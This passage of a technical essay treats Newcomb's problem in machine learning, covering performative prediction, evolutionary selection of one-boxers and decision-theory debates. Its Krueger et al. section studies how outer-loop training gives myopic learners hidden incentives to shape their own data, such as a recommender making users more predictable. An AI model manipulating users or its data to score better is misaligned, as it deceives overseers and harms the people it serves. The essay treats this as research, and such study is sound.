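Optimal points are also harder to find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that a model can be checked for stability using only the data from its own deployment, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on the data its own deployment would produce. This may be why much of the research looks for stable points. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the framework to agents that act, and proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable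 policy under certain assumptions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds stable points with exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method. In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy is to two-box, so a faster method of finding stable policies would lead to two-boxing sooner.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, aim for the optimal policy instead. They prove that the slope of a policy's value is

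∇V = E[ Σ γᵗ { A (∇ log π + ∇ log P) + ∇r } ]

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode. A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The ∇ log π term is the ordinary policy gradient that REINFORCE estimates. ∇ log P describes how the next state's probabilities change with the policy's parameters, and ∇r describes how the rewards change. Newcomb's problem has no next state, so the ∇ log P term is zero. For either action, the expected reward rises with p at a slope of 10, so ∇r is 10. Adding REINFORCE's −5 gives +5 again.

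Basu and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm and tested it in a grid world whose dynamics change with the policy. Over 20 runs of 1,000 iterations, its average return rose from about 0 to about 18, while the return of an algorithm designed to find stable policies stayed near 0. The grid world is the only benchmark available for such methods, so it is unclear how far the result generalizes.

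Their convergence guarantee is loose. In the case they work out in most detail, where rewards lie between −R and R, the final policy may fall short of the best one by up to R/(1 − γ), which is half the range of possible returns. In Newcomb's problem, the largest reward is 15 and a pure two-boxer falls short by 5, so a bound of this size would not rule out two-boxing.

The algorithm also requires ∇ log P and ∇r, and a developer seldom has a formula for how a predictor will respond. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* avoids this requirement by estimating the objective's gradient from the returns of slightly altered policies, much as an evolution strategy does. The paper proves that this method reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time if the objective's regularizing term is strong enough.

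### The predictor must read the candidate

The environment term appears in the scores only if the predictor reads the candidate that the trainer is scoring. Suppose that, in the comparison of p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, the predictor had only a copy of the unperturbed policy. It would fill the box half the time for both candidates. The candidate with p = 0.4 would earn 8 and the candidate with p = 0.6 would earn 7, so the evolution strategy would lower p.

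Many predictors have information of this kind. If a company tests ten driving styles on public roads and other drivers recognize only the make of car, they will respond to the average of the ten styles. A trading partner may have studied last year's version of a program rather than the current one.

A short calculation, which is original and not a published result, covers the cases in between. Let κ be the weight of the candidate in what the predictor reads, and let m be the average one-boxing probability in the population, or that of the old copy. The predictor fills the box with probability κp + (1 − κ)m, so the candidate's average score is

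10[κp + (1 − κ)m] + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10(1 − κ)m + (10κ − 5)p

All the candidates face the same m, so it shifts their scores equally and does not affect the ranking. The slope in p is 10κ − 5, so selection favors one-boxing only when κ is above one half. With the usual sums of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the slope is 1,000,000κ − 1,000, and κ only has to exceed 0.001. A developer who wants one-boxers can therefore increase the prize in the opaque box or make sure the predictor examines each candidate.

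At κ = 0 the slope is −5, the same as for REINFORCE, so running complete policies and comparing their total returns is not enough to produce one-boxers.

When the predictor reads only the population average, a full box is a public good. One-boxers keep the average high, and two-boxers benefit without contributing. If 90% of a population always one-boxes and the rest always two-box, one-boxers average 9 and two-boxers average 14. Two-boxers therefore leave more copies, the average falls, and the predictor fills the box less often. Eventually each agent earns 5, although each would earn 10 if everyone one-boxed.

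The software of Alexander and colleagues shows one way to keep κ at 1 in training. A developer gives the environment the program that creates the agent, and the environment makes its own copy of the agent and trains it alongside the original. The environment can then use the copy to check what the current agent would do in a situation the agent has not met. This works only if two copies with the same training act the same way, so agents that use random numbers need to share them.

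If the forecast also copies the action taken with probability λ, and otherwise comes from the mixture of p and m, the slope is

10[λ + (1 − λ)κ] − 5

Per-action learning has a slope of only 10λ − 5, so whole-policy scoring favors one-boxing more strongly whenever κ is above zero and λ is below one. For example, if λ is 0.25, per-action learning leads to two-boxing, while whole-policy scoring favors one-boxing once κ exceeds one third.

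The condition 10κ > 5 has the form of Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology. According to this rule, a gene for helping others spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is the relatedness between them. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derives a version of the rule without mentioning family ties. He considers individuals who meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. Cooperation spreads if

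R × benefit > cost

where R is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does. In Newcomb's problem the cost of one-boxing is 5 and the benefit of a full box is 10. A pure one-boxer finds the box full with probability κ + (1 − κ)m and a pure two-boxer with probability (1 − κ)m. The difference is κ, which therefore takes the place of R.

The rule takes this simple form because costs and benefits are additive. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) points out that Hamilton's original derivation assumed this additivity. The assumption holds here because two-boxing pays 5 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. If the contents of one box affected the value of the other, the critical κ could depend on how many one-boxers were already in the population.

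### Covariance and causal effect

Skyrms quotes Hamilton's remark that it makes no difference why altruists end up with altruists. They may be relatives, they may recognize each other, or a gene may lead them to prefer the same habitat. Selection is equally indifferent to the reason why some policies meet full boxes more often than others. One can see this from the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in a population's average trait. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives it in a form that, with p as the trait, becomes

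Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p̄ is the average one-boxing probability and w is a candidate's relative fitness, which is its number of copies divided by the population average. The covariance measures how strongly a higher p is associated with leaving more copies. The last term measures changes in p between a candidate and its copies, for example through mutation.

Suppose that κ is 1, that half of a population has p = 0.4 and scores 7, and that the other half has p = 0.6 and scores 8. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their scores, their relative fitnesses are 0.933 and 1.067, and the covariance between fitness and p is about 0.0067. The average p therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5067 in one generation. Frank shows that this covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait times the trait's variance. The step is small here mainly because the variance is only 0.01.

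The last term matters when candidates learn between scorings. If training on per-action credit lowers each candidate's p by 0.01, the last term is −0.01 and outweighs the gain from selection. The average p then falls even though selection favors one-boxing in every generation.

Frank describes the equation as a notation for change. It holds regardless of what causes the covariance, so selection can favor a trait that doesn't benefit its bearers. Suppose a developer runs candidates on two servers. On server A the opaque box is always full, and on server B it is always empty, so no policy affects it. By chance, 80% of the one-boxers start on A and 80% of the two-boxers start on B. One-boxers then average 8 and two-boxers average 7. The one-boxers leave more copies, although each would have earned 5 more by two-boxing.

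This advantage does not last. If the developer assigns the copies to servers at random, the covariance changes sign in the next generation. If the copies stay on their parent's server, the two-boxers on A earn 15 per round, more than anyone else, and eventually take over. But a developer who stopped after one generation could wrongly conclude that the selection results showed a reason to one-box.

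An evolution strategy avoids this mistake because it changes each candidate's parameters by random noise ε. On average, candidates with a higher p therefore face the same servers, opponents and starting conditions as candidates with a lower p, so any systematic difference in their returns must come from the change in parameters. The method works like a randomized medical trial, with the perturbation in place of the drug. It isolates the causal effect only if the assignment of candidates to servers does not depend on ε.

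The causal effect of the parameters includes the predictor's response, because the predictor reads the parameters before it fills the box. An evolution strategy therefore does not need to treat an action as evidence about the forecast to produce one-boxing. Perdomo and colleagues likewise describe D(θ) as the result of an intervention that sets a model's parameters to θ. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* recounts how evolutionary biologists have also used interventions to give the Price equation a causal meaning.

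Selection need not raise the average score either. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to show that, without mutation, average fitness always rises when types differ in fitness. The derivation assumes that each type's fitness is fixed. When the predictor reads the population average, a one-boxer's score depends on how many other one-boxers there are, so the result does not hold. In a population split evenly between the two types, one-boxers score 5 and two-boxers score 10, for an average of 7.5. After one round of proportional copying, one-boxers make up a third of the population and the average score falls to 6.7.

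### A predictor with a threshold

Even a predictor that reads every candidate can defeat selection if it responds abruptly. Suppose that it fills the box only if p is at least 0.9. The following calculations are again original. Below the threshold a candidate earns 5(1 − p), and from the threshold upward it earns 10 + 5(1 − p):

| p | Opaque box | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | 5 |
| 0.5 | Empty | 2.5 |
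| 0.89 | Empty | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | Full | 10.5 |
| 1 | Full | 10 |

A population of two-boxers stays at p = 0 unless a single mutation crosses the gap to 0.9. A mutant with p = 0.1 scores 4.5 and one with p = 0.5 scores 2.5, so selection removes both before they can lead to 0.9. If mutations have a standard deviation of 0.1, a jump of 0.9 is nine standard deviations and in practice never happens. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about one mutant in 740 crosses the gap, and with 0.5 about one in 28 does.

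In an evolutionary algorithm, a single mutant can be enough, because it scores at least 10 while the others score 5, and it soon leaves many copies. An evolution strategy averages over all its perturbations, so the few candidates that land above 0.9 must outweigh the losses of those in the gap. Starting from p = 0, it moves upward only if σ is larger than about 0.6, assuming it treats values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

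Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, found a similar pattern in simple landscapes with two parameters. In one, a strip of zero fitness lay across the path to higher scores. An evolution strategy with large perturbations (σ = 0.18) crossed the strip, but ordinary gradient ascent and the same strategy with smaller perturbations did not. In a control landscape with nothing to gain beyond the drop, the strategy with large perturbations did not go over the edge. This shows that it crossed the strip because some of its candidates had sampled the other side. Crossing is harder with the threshold predictor, since scores fall steadily all the way to the threshold.

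The easiest remedy is to start with a varied population. If 100 candidates start with values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1, about ten of them have p of at least 0.9, and those ten outscore the rest from the first generation.

Once selection has crossed the gap, it favors a p of about 0.9 over pure one-boxing. The predictor fills the box at every p between 0.9 and 1, so only the action term varies in that range, and lower values of p score higher. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps its best candidates therefore settles at about 0.9. Its agents take both boxes one time in ten and collect 15 when they do.

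An evolution strategy stops at a slightly higher p. Lehman and colleagues point out that it maximizes the average score of a cloud of perturbed candidates, which draws it toward policies that still do well after small changes. If the cloud were centered at exactly p = 0.9, half the candidates would fall below the threshold and score about 0.5. With σ = 0.02, the best center is about 0.95.

A less exact predictor makes one-boxing easier to reach. Suppose the predictor does not know p but runs the candidate ten times and fills the box if the candidate one-boxes at least nine times. The probability of a full box is then 10p⁹ − 9p¹⁰, which rises gradually instead of jumping at 0.9. The slope of the candidate's score is 900p⁸(1 − p) − 5, which is positive from about p = 0.58 to about p = 0.994. Small mutations can therefore move a population from p = 0.6 to nearly pure one-boxing, but a population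 that starts below 0.58 still moves toward two-boxing.

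## Evolutionary models in which one-boxers win, and what they prove

At least two evolutionary models set one-boxers against two-boxers, and in both the one-boxers win if the predictor is accurate enough. Defenders of one-boxing argue that a way of choosing that wins under such conditions is also the rational one. Causal decision theorists agree that one-boxers earn more, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational.

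### Predictors who can see an agent's type

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model the problem as a game between randomly matched members of two populations, predictors and predictees. Each predictor observes the predictee's type and can therefore tell what the predictee will choose. Albert and Heiner published a journal version in 2003.

One type of predictee calculates expected payoffs using what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, which takes the predictee's own predictability into account. The other type uses the Disconnection Principle, which ignores that predictability.

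The opaque box contains 10 or 0, and the transparent one contains 5. A Backtracker reasons roughly like this: "If I one-box, I must be the type that one-boxes, so the predictor has filled the opaque box and I get 10. If I two-box, the predictor has left it empty and I get 5." A predictee of the other type treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed and takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

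Economists call this approach indirect evolution because selection acts on inherited preferences or ways of reasoning rather than directly on choices. These traits determine what individuals choose, and the payoffs then determine how many descendants they leave. Albert and Heiner cite earlier work of this kind on trust and moral attitudes, including a 1987 paper in which the economist Robert H. Frank asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience if they could choose one.

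Albert and Heiner find that evolution favors the Backtracking Principle as long as predictees are predictable. If individuals leave copies in proportion to their payoffs, Backtrackers leave twice as many copies as the other type, so a population that starts with 1% Backtrackers would have a majority of them after seven generations (this calculation is not Albert and Heiner's). If the predictors could not see types, κ would be zero and selection would favor two-boxers.

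Albert and Heiner include an explicit causal analysis to show that the result does not rely on a choice changing the contents of a box that someone has already filled. A predictee's type exists before the game starts, and it influences both the forecast, because the predictor observes it, and the choice, because the predictee reasons with it. If an experimenter changed the type beforehand, the forecast and the choice would both change, but forcing a different choice once the box was full or empty would not change its contents. Selection compares types, so it responds to the effect of having a different type from the start.

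Backtrackers therefore do well for ordinary causal reasons, even if backtracking is a mistaken way to think about the effects of a choice. A predictee who one-boxed out of superstition would do just as well, as long as the predictor could recognize the superstition.

### A simulation with transparent boxes

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses simulation to compare causal decision theory with functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An agent that follows functional decision theory asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best result, assuming that the same output appears wherever someone else runs or models that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the agent treats its choice and the prediction as results of the same procedure, so it one-boxes if the predictor is accurate enough.

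Topper uses a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the larger box only if it expects the agent to leave the smaller one behind on seeing both full. An agent that finds the larger box empty simply takes the money in the smaller one. Let H be the sum in the larger box, L the sum in the smaller one, and q the predictor's accuracy. The average payoffs are

One-boxing: qH + (1 − q)L

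Two-boxing: (1 − q)(H + L) + qL

One-boxing pays more when

q > H / (2H − L)

In Topper's main simulation, H is 10,000 and L is 1,000, so the threshold is about 0.526. With 10 and 5 in the boxes, the threshold would be 0.667, or 0.75 if the larger box were opaque. Transparency lowers the threshold because a one-boxer the predictor misjudges can see that the larger box is empty and take the 5 instead.

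The simulation starts with 3,000 agents, half causal and half functional, and a predictor with 99% accuracy. Every agent plays 100 rounds per generation, and the program totals each agent's earnings. It then copies 1% of the agents, chosen with a bias toward high earners, and removes 1%, chosen with a bias toward low earners. To simulate mutation, it also gives a random type to 0.1% of the agents.

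Functional agents average 9,910 per round and causal agents 1,100, so in the first generation about 27 of the 30 new copies will be functional agents. The program will remove about 27 causal agents and 3 functional ones. Topper reports that functional agents took over quickly. Even when the population started with only causal agents, it reached the same composition within 200 generations.

Topper then drew the payoffs at random between 1 and 1,000,000 and the accuracy at random between 0.5 and 1. Functional agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy in those three was 0.689. Causal agents did not necessarily win the others, because when the accuracy is below the threshold, functional agents also two-box, so the two types earn the same and selection favors neither. By the formula above, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff in about 61% of such draws,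 so three takeovers in six runs is close to the expected number.

### Agents that recognize one another

Topper's second simulation uses the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population contains equal numbers of Defectors, Cooperators and functional agents. Defectors always defect, as causal agents would.

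Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the opponent's type, which is correct 90% of the time. Functional agents cooperate if the signal identifies the opponent as functional, because another functional agent that receives the same signal will make the same choice. Otherwise they defect. They do not cooperate with Cooperators, who would cooperate anyway. Topper's formulas give these averages for the first generation:

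| Player | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against a functional agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

Functional agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the first two types, because they sometimes misread the signal and cooperate. They make up for this when they meet other functional agents, against whom they earn 2.4 more than Defectors do.

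This advantage depends on the signal's accuracy. Topper found that functional agents never cooperated when the accuracy was 0.6 or lower, and that they eventually took over at about 0.65. The payoffs imply nearly the same threshold. Once the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, cooperating in response to a functional signal is advantageous if 4q² − q − 1 is positive, which is true when the accuracy q is above 0.64.

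The outcome also depends on how common functional agents are. When Topper started with about nine Defectors for every functional agent, the functional agents took over with mutation, but without it the ratio stayed about the same. If functional agents are rare enough, an opponent who appears to be one is probably a Defector that the signal has misidentified, so functional agents defect too and earn no more than Defectors. Mutation keeps adding functional agents until they meet one another often enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

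Topper says that cooperation began when the two types were about equally common. Judging by the payoffs, it should have begun earlier, because an agent that always cooperated on a functional signal would earn more than a Defector once its type made up about 6% of the population. The timing of the takeover may therefore depend on details of the program.

One-boxers do not face this obstacle when the predictor reads each agent separately. A single one-boxer in a population of two-boxers earns the full 10, whereas a single functional agent in the prisoner's dilemma has no one to cooperate with.

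Heiner (2002), in *Robust Evolution Of Contingent Cooperation In Pure One-Shot Prisoners' Dilemmas. Part I*, found a similar obstacle for cooperators who protect themselves by choosing whom to play with and when to leave. These cooperators cannot survive among a large majority of unconditional defectors if players discount future payoffs at all or lose any payoff by looking for another partner.

### What the models leave open

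Both models select among hand-written types. Albert and Heiner's predictees already use one of two principles, and a mutation in Topper's program replaces one complete type with another. Neither model shows that a search would find the winning type if it had to build that type through small changes.

How much this matters depends on the problem. A search can easily find a program that always one-boxes, since a single instruction is enough. A threshold predictor makes one-boxing harder to find if the search can only change its probability in small steps. An agent that cooperates only with its own kind is even harder to find, since it must read a signal, judge how reliable the signal is, and know that similar agents will decide alike.

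Topper's program gave the functional agents the payoffs, the accuracy of the signals, the mix of types in the population and the assumption that other functional agents would decide as they did, so they did not have to discover any of this. Topper says the biggest open problem in functional decision theory is that nobody knows how to detect such connections between decisions from raw data. An agent that learns from experience would have to solve this problem or find a simpler rule that leads to the same choices.

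The design also ensured that, apart from chance, functional agents would do at least as well as causal agents in Newcomb's problem. Functional agents calculate the average payoff of one-boxing and of two-boxing and choose the option with the higher one, while causal agents always two-box. The simulation therefore illustrates the advantage of comparing policies but does not test it severely.

In a third game, the programmer's choices matter even more. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the players whose numbers are closest to two thirds of the average earn the most. One third of the players guess at random, one third are causal and one third are functional. In the first round, the causal agents guess 23.68. The functional agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average.

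The causal agents miss because Topper programmed them to leave other causal agents out of their estimate. Topper concedes that this makes them "rather shallow." A causal agent that estimated everyone's guesses correctly would have named almost the same number as a functional agent, since one guess among 10,000 hardly affects the average. The functional agents' success in this game is therefore weak evidence against causal decision theory.

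In the Newcomb simulation, a program that always one-boxed would earn the same 9,910 as a functional agent, so selection in this environment cannot favor functional reasoning over a fixed habit. Selection could favor functional reasoning if the same population sometimes faced predictors below the accuracy threshold, because a functional agent would then switch to two-boxing, while the fixed one-boxer would lose money.

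### From higher earnings to rational choice

Topper hopes that the simulations will help settle what it means to be rational. The argument from success under selection to the rationality of one-boxing needs five premises:

1. Agents disposed to one-box earn more on average than agents disposed to two-box.
2. They earn more because of that disposition, and not because they are luckier, better informed or better at calculating.
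3. The predictor rewards an expected choice, not a particular way of reasoning.
4. If one way of making decisions reliably earns more than another under equal conditions, it is the more rational of the two.
5. An act is rational if the most rational way of making decisions leads to it.

If all five are true, one-boxing is rational.

The simulations support the claim that one-boxers earn more and, since Topper's agents differ only in type, the claim that their type is the cause. But the formulas already imply both. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, observes that decision theorists can use thought experiments instead of controlled trials because the description of a problem already determines how well each kind of agent will do. The simulations also show how fast one-boxers spread and whether they can invade, but this does not strengthen the argument that one-boxing is rational.

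The premises that link success to rationality need separate support. Greene quotes two philosophers who defend versions of the link. David Gauthier proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. Christopher Meacham's more cautious principle is that if we expect users of one theory to be richer in general than users of another, we have a prima facie reason to prefer the first.

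Greene defends the link by comparing decision theory to medical research. A pharmacist gives patients different drugs and sees how many recover. Likewise, a decision theorist can imagine agents who differ only in their decision theory and work out how well each one does. For the comparison to be fair, all the agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. Greene says that judging a theory by agents with false beliefs is like judging a flu treatment by patients who wrongly think they have the flu.

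The approach goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied coordination. Suppose two people who cannot communicate each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and players who choose at random match half the time. Most people say heads, so they match more often. Schelling held that the rule that works best in such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

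Greene calls theories that meet this standard "success-first." Such theories can disagree with evidential decision theory, even though evidential theorists do well in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the boxes are transparent, an evidential theorist who sees the $1,000,000 also takes the other $1,000. A reliable predictor foresees this and usually leaves the larger box empty, so evidential theorists do no better than causal theorists.

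A success-first theory also does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. In one standard example, a bodily condition causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, but neither the decision to smoke nor the decision theory behind it affects who has the condition. People following different decision theories would therefore get cancer at the same rate, and those whose theory let them smoke would enjoy themselves more. Greene concludes that abstaining is irrational, which is also what causal decision theory implies.

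### The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality

The question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" sums up the one-boxer's challenge. Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended causal decision theory against it, as did David Lewis in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" They argued that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational choice, so the wealth of one-boxers does not show that one-boxing is rational.

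James Joyce's version of the problem, which Greene quotes, shows why this reply is persuasive. On Friday, a wealthy psychologist predicts whether you will accept an offer of $1,000. He deposits $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expects you to refuse, and nothing if he expects you to accept. On Monday, he stops you on your way to the bank and makes the offer. Your balance is already fixed, so you will be $1,000 richer if you accept than if you refuse, whether or not he made the deposit.

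People who refuse are mostly millionaires and people who accept mostly are not. But a causal theorist will say this compares people with different balances. Among people with the same balance, those who accept are always $1,000 ahead. By Monday the poor accepters had no chance to become rich, so they did not waste one by accepting.

Greene accepts this reasoning about the act. If we hold the deposit fixed and vary only the choice, accepting yields more money. If we instead vary the decision theory before Friday, people whose theory tells them to refuse usually get $1,000,000, and the others usually get $1,000. Both comparisons measure ordinary causal effects, so Greene thinks the two sides disagree about whether to evaluate acts or decision theories, not about how to define expected utility. Similarly, in training, per-action credit assignment evaluates acts, while whole-policy scoring evaluates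 the policies that produce them.

Greene also objects to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. The psychologist makes the deposit if he expects a refusal, however the person arrives at it. A causal theorist who refused by mistake would also receive $1,000,000 if the psychologist foresaw the mistake. A problem that paid people for being evidential decision theorists would be quite different, and nobody should judge a theory by it. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making the narrower claim that the predictor rewards an expected choice that happens to be irrational. They can say this consistently, but they must then accept that rational people do worse in such problems.

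Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their argument in a similar way. They grant that someone could design a problem to punish the users of any given theory. They claim an advantage for functional decision theory only where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on its behavior in the problem at hand, whatever theory produced that behavior. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post about their theory, the principle behind their argument is that one should measure the rationality of a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent.

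These answers show that the predictor does not discriminate against a theory by name, but a causal theorist can accept them without judging an act by the success of the disposition behind it. Greene finds it odd to count rationality as a handicap when agents do not differ in ability, belief or luck. A causal theorist can reply that a predictor can make any disposition a handicap by punishing it, even a rational one. The reply that one-boxing is irrational also needs independent support, because it explains how one-boxers could be rich and irrational but gives no reason to think that they are irrational.

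An evolutionary model cannot settle the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers, because both sides predict the same winners. Philosophers were far from a consensus in an older survey reported in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*. Of the 931 respondents, 31% favored two-boxing, 21% favored one-boxing and 47% gave some other answer. Among the 31 specialists in decision theory, 61% favored two-boxing and 26% one-boxing.

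### Choosing a program before the predictor reads it

The disagreement mostly disappears if the choice comes early enough. *The Newcomb problem* (Burgess, 2004) defends two-boxing but divides the problem into two stages. The first ends when the predictor has gathered the information used for the forecast. Until then, a person can still influence what goes into the opaque box, and Burgess advises them to commit to one-boxing.

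A developer who chooses between two programs at the first stage can apply causal decision theory directly. The program causes the forecast, because the predictor will read it. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let e again be the probability that the box is full once the predictor has finished:

| Time of the choice | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
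|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor reads the program | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| After the predictor has filled the box or left it empty | 10e | 10e + 5 |

At the first stage, a causal developer gets the same two numbers as an evidential or functional developer and chooses the one-boxer. They can still disagree about the second stage.

A causal theorist therefore has a reason not to build a program that always follows causal decision theory. Such a program might plan to one-box while the predictor examined it, but it would reconsider once the box was full, and a good predictor would foresee this. In *Timeless decision theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) similarly argues that, on a large class of problems, a causal decision-maker who had the option would choose to imitate an agent that follows timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.

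A developer can choose one-boxing more easily than a person can. Topper points out that a causal agent needs some way to bind itself, which usually requires a sacrifice. With the payoffs above, the agent would give up as much as 4.8 for a commitment that the predictor could verify. A developer choosing between two otherwise similar programs can get the same benefit just by releasing the one-boxer.

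Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* goes further and argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. He extends their theory with models in which the agent represents how its own beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions. A developer doesn't need to accept this argument, because the ordinary causal calculation at the first stage already favors the one-boxer.

The developer still has to find out whether the predictor is accurate enough, whether the program will meet such predictors often, and what else a one-boxing disposition might lead it to do. The answers don't depend on which theory of rational choice is correct.

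The dispute can return if the predictor gathers its information before the developer chooses. Suppose a trading partner studies a company's past products in January, forecasts what kind of program the company will build next, and fixes the terms of trade. In March, the company chooses the program. A causal developer would choose a two-boxer, because nothing the company does in March can change the terms. An evidential developer might still choose a one-boxer, because that choice would be evidence of good terms. Whole-policy scoring in March would also pick the two-boxer, since κ would be zero.

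## What happened when an outer loop was added to short-sighted learners

Albert and Heiner, like Topper, selected among fixed types that never learned. Machine-learning developers usually select among networks that are still learning, and per-action credit assignment can pull those networks toward two-boxing between rounds of selection. The closest experiment to this is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which added an outer loop to learners that ignored the future and checked whether their behavior changed.

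Krueger and colleagues were worried about algorithms that change their own data. A news recommender, for example, can score better by predicting clicks more accurately or by making its users more predictable. A developer might hope to rule out the second method by training the recommender only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether a learner trained this way stays short-sighted, so in their main test they count defecting as a pass and cooperating as a failure. A developer who wanted one-boxers would count cooperating as the pass.

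### A prisoner's dilemma against the previous move

At each step the agent cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on this action and on its own previous action:

| | Previous action: cooperate | Previous action: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. Always defecting therefore gives a reward of −1/2 per step, while always cooperating gives 0. Multiplying each reward by 10 and adding 10 gives 10, 0, 15 and 5. These are the payoffs of the two boxes, with the previous action in place of the forecast.

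The inner learner is REINFORCE with a single adjustable parameter, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of defecting. The agent observes nothing, so its choice cannot depend on its last move. Its discount factor is 0, so it credits each action only with the reward from the same step. An agent that cooperates with probability p receives an average reward of (p − 1)/2, which rises with p, but the update reflects only the immediate effect of cooperating, which lowers that step's reward by 1/2. Without an outer loop, these learners almost always ended up defecting.

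Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, running 10, 100 or 1,000 learners in parallel. After each interval of T steps, the outer loop replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly varied the learning rates. The rewards and the inner learner's discount factor of 0 stayed the same. Many agents now cooperated, provided the population was large and the interval short.

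Short intervals help because selection happens more often and the inner learner has less time to return to defection. Large populations help because they are more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners. The outer loop depends on these outliers because it never varies the policy parameter p itself. Differences in p come only from the random starting values and the noise in REINFORCE.

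The outer loop ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval rather than by their total return, so the experiment is not a pure case of whole-policy scoring. On average this reward still rises with p, since the previous action usually came from nearly the same policy. But it is a noisy measure, and the highest reward, 1/2, goes to a learner that cooperated on the previous step and defected on the last one.

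A second test replaced actions with predictions and gave a similar result. A model predicts two random numbers that are both 0 on average, so its best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent kept their guesses near 0, while large populations with an outer loop often moved theirs above 0.5.

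### A longer horizon or a correlation

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer time horizon than the inner learner. If T is 10, a learner that cooperates on the ninth step receives the benefit on the tenth, when the outer loop records the learner's reward.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared at T = 1, when the outer loop acts after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation between a learner's policy and the state it left behind. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated one step ago, so it probably starts from the better state. Cooperators therefore tend to have higher rewards, even though their current action does not cause those rewards.

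They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and receive 0, with selection after every step. Suppose agent 1 switches to defection. It receives 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over agent 2. On the next step, agent 2 receives 1/2 because its previous action, taken before the copying, was cooperation. Agent 1 has now defected twice in a row and receives −1/2, so the outer loop replaces it with a copy of agent 2. If one follows the same rules a step further, both agents defect after defecting and receive −1/2, while the other three still receive 0. Selection then starts replacing the defectors with cooperators. A defector does better than a cooperator for only one step after each copying, which is too short for defection to take over.

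Two control experiments each kept one mechanism and removed the other. In the first, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the summed reward of the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. This is what we would expect if the longer horizon caused the cooperation, since the reward from a single step doesn't reflect an action's later consequences.

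The second control was a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0, random exploration on 10% of steps and no outer loop, so it learned only from immediate rewards. It still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs. Each of its Q-values was the average of all past rewards for that action. These averages combined periods when it mostly cooperated with periods when it mostly defected, which favored cooperation, just as old records can favor one-boxing. In the cooperative runs, both Q-values stayed near −0.07, which is the average reward of an agent that cooperates 86% of the time.

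The second control is weaker evidence than the 3 successes in 5 suggest. Over 30 runs, including those 5, the Q-learner cooperated in 10. It cooperated only when the experimenters set its starting conditions by hand, giving it one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and an initial state of cooperation. From an ordinary start it always learned to defect. Some cooperative runs lasted 50,000 steps, but Krueger and colleagues did not prove that the cooperation was permanent. The controls show that either mechanism alone can produce cooperation, but not how much each contributed to population-based training at longer intervals.

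### Moving learners between environments

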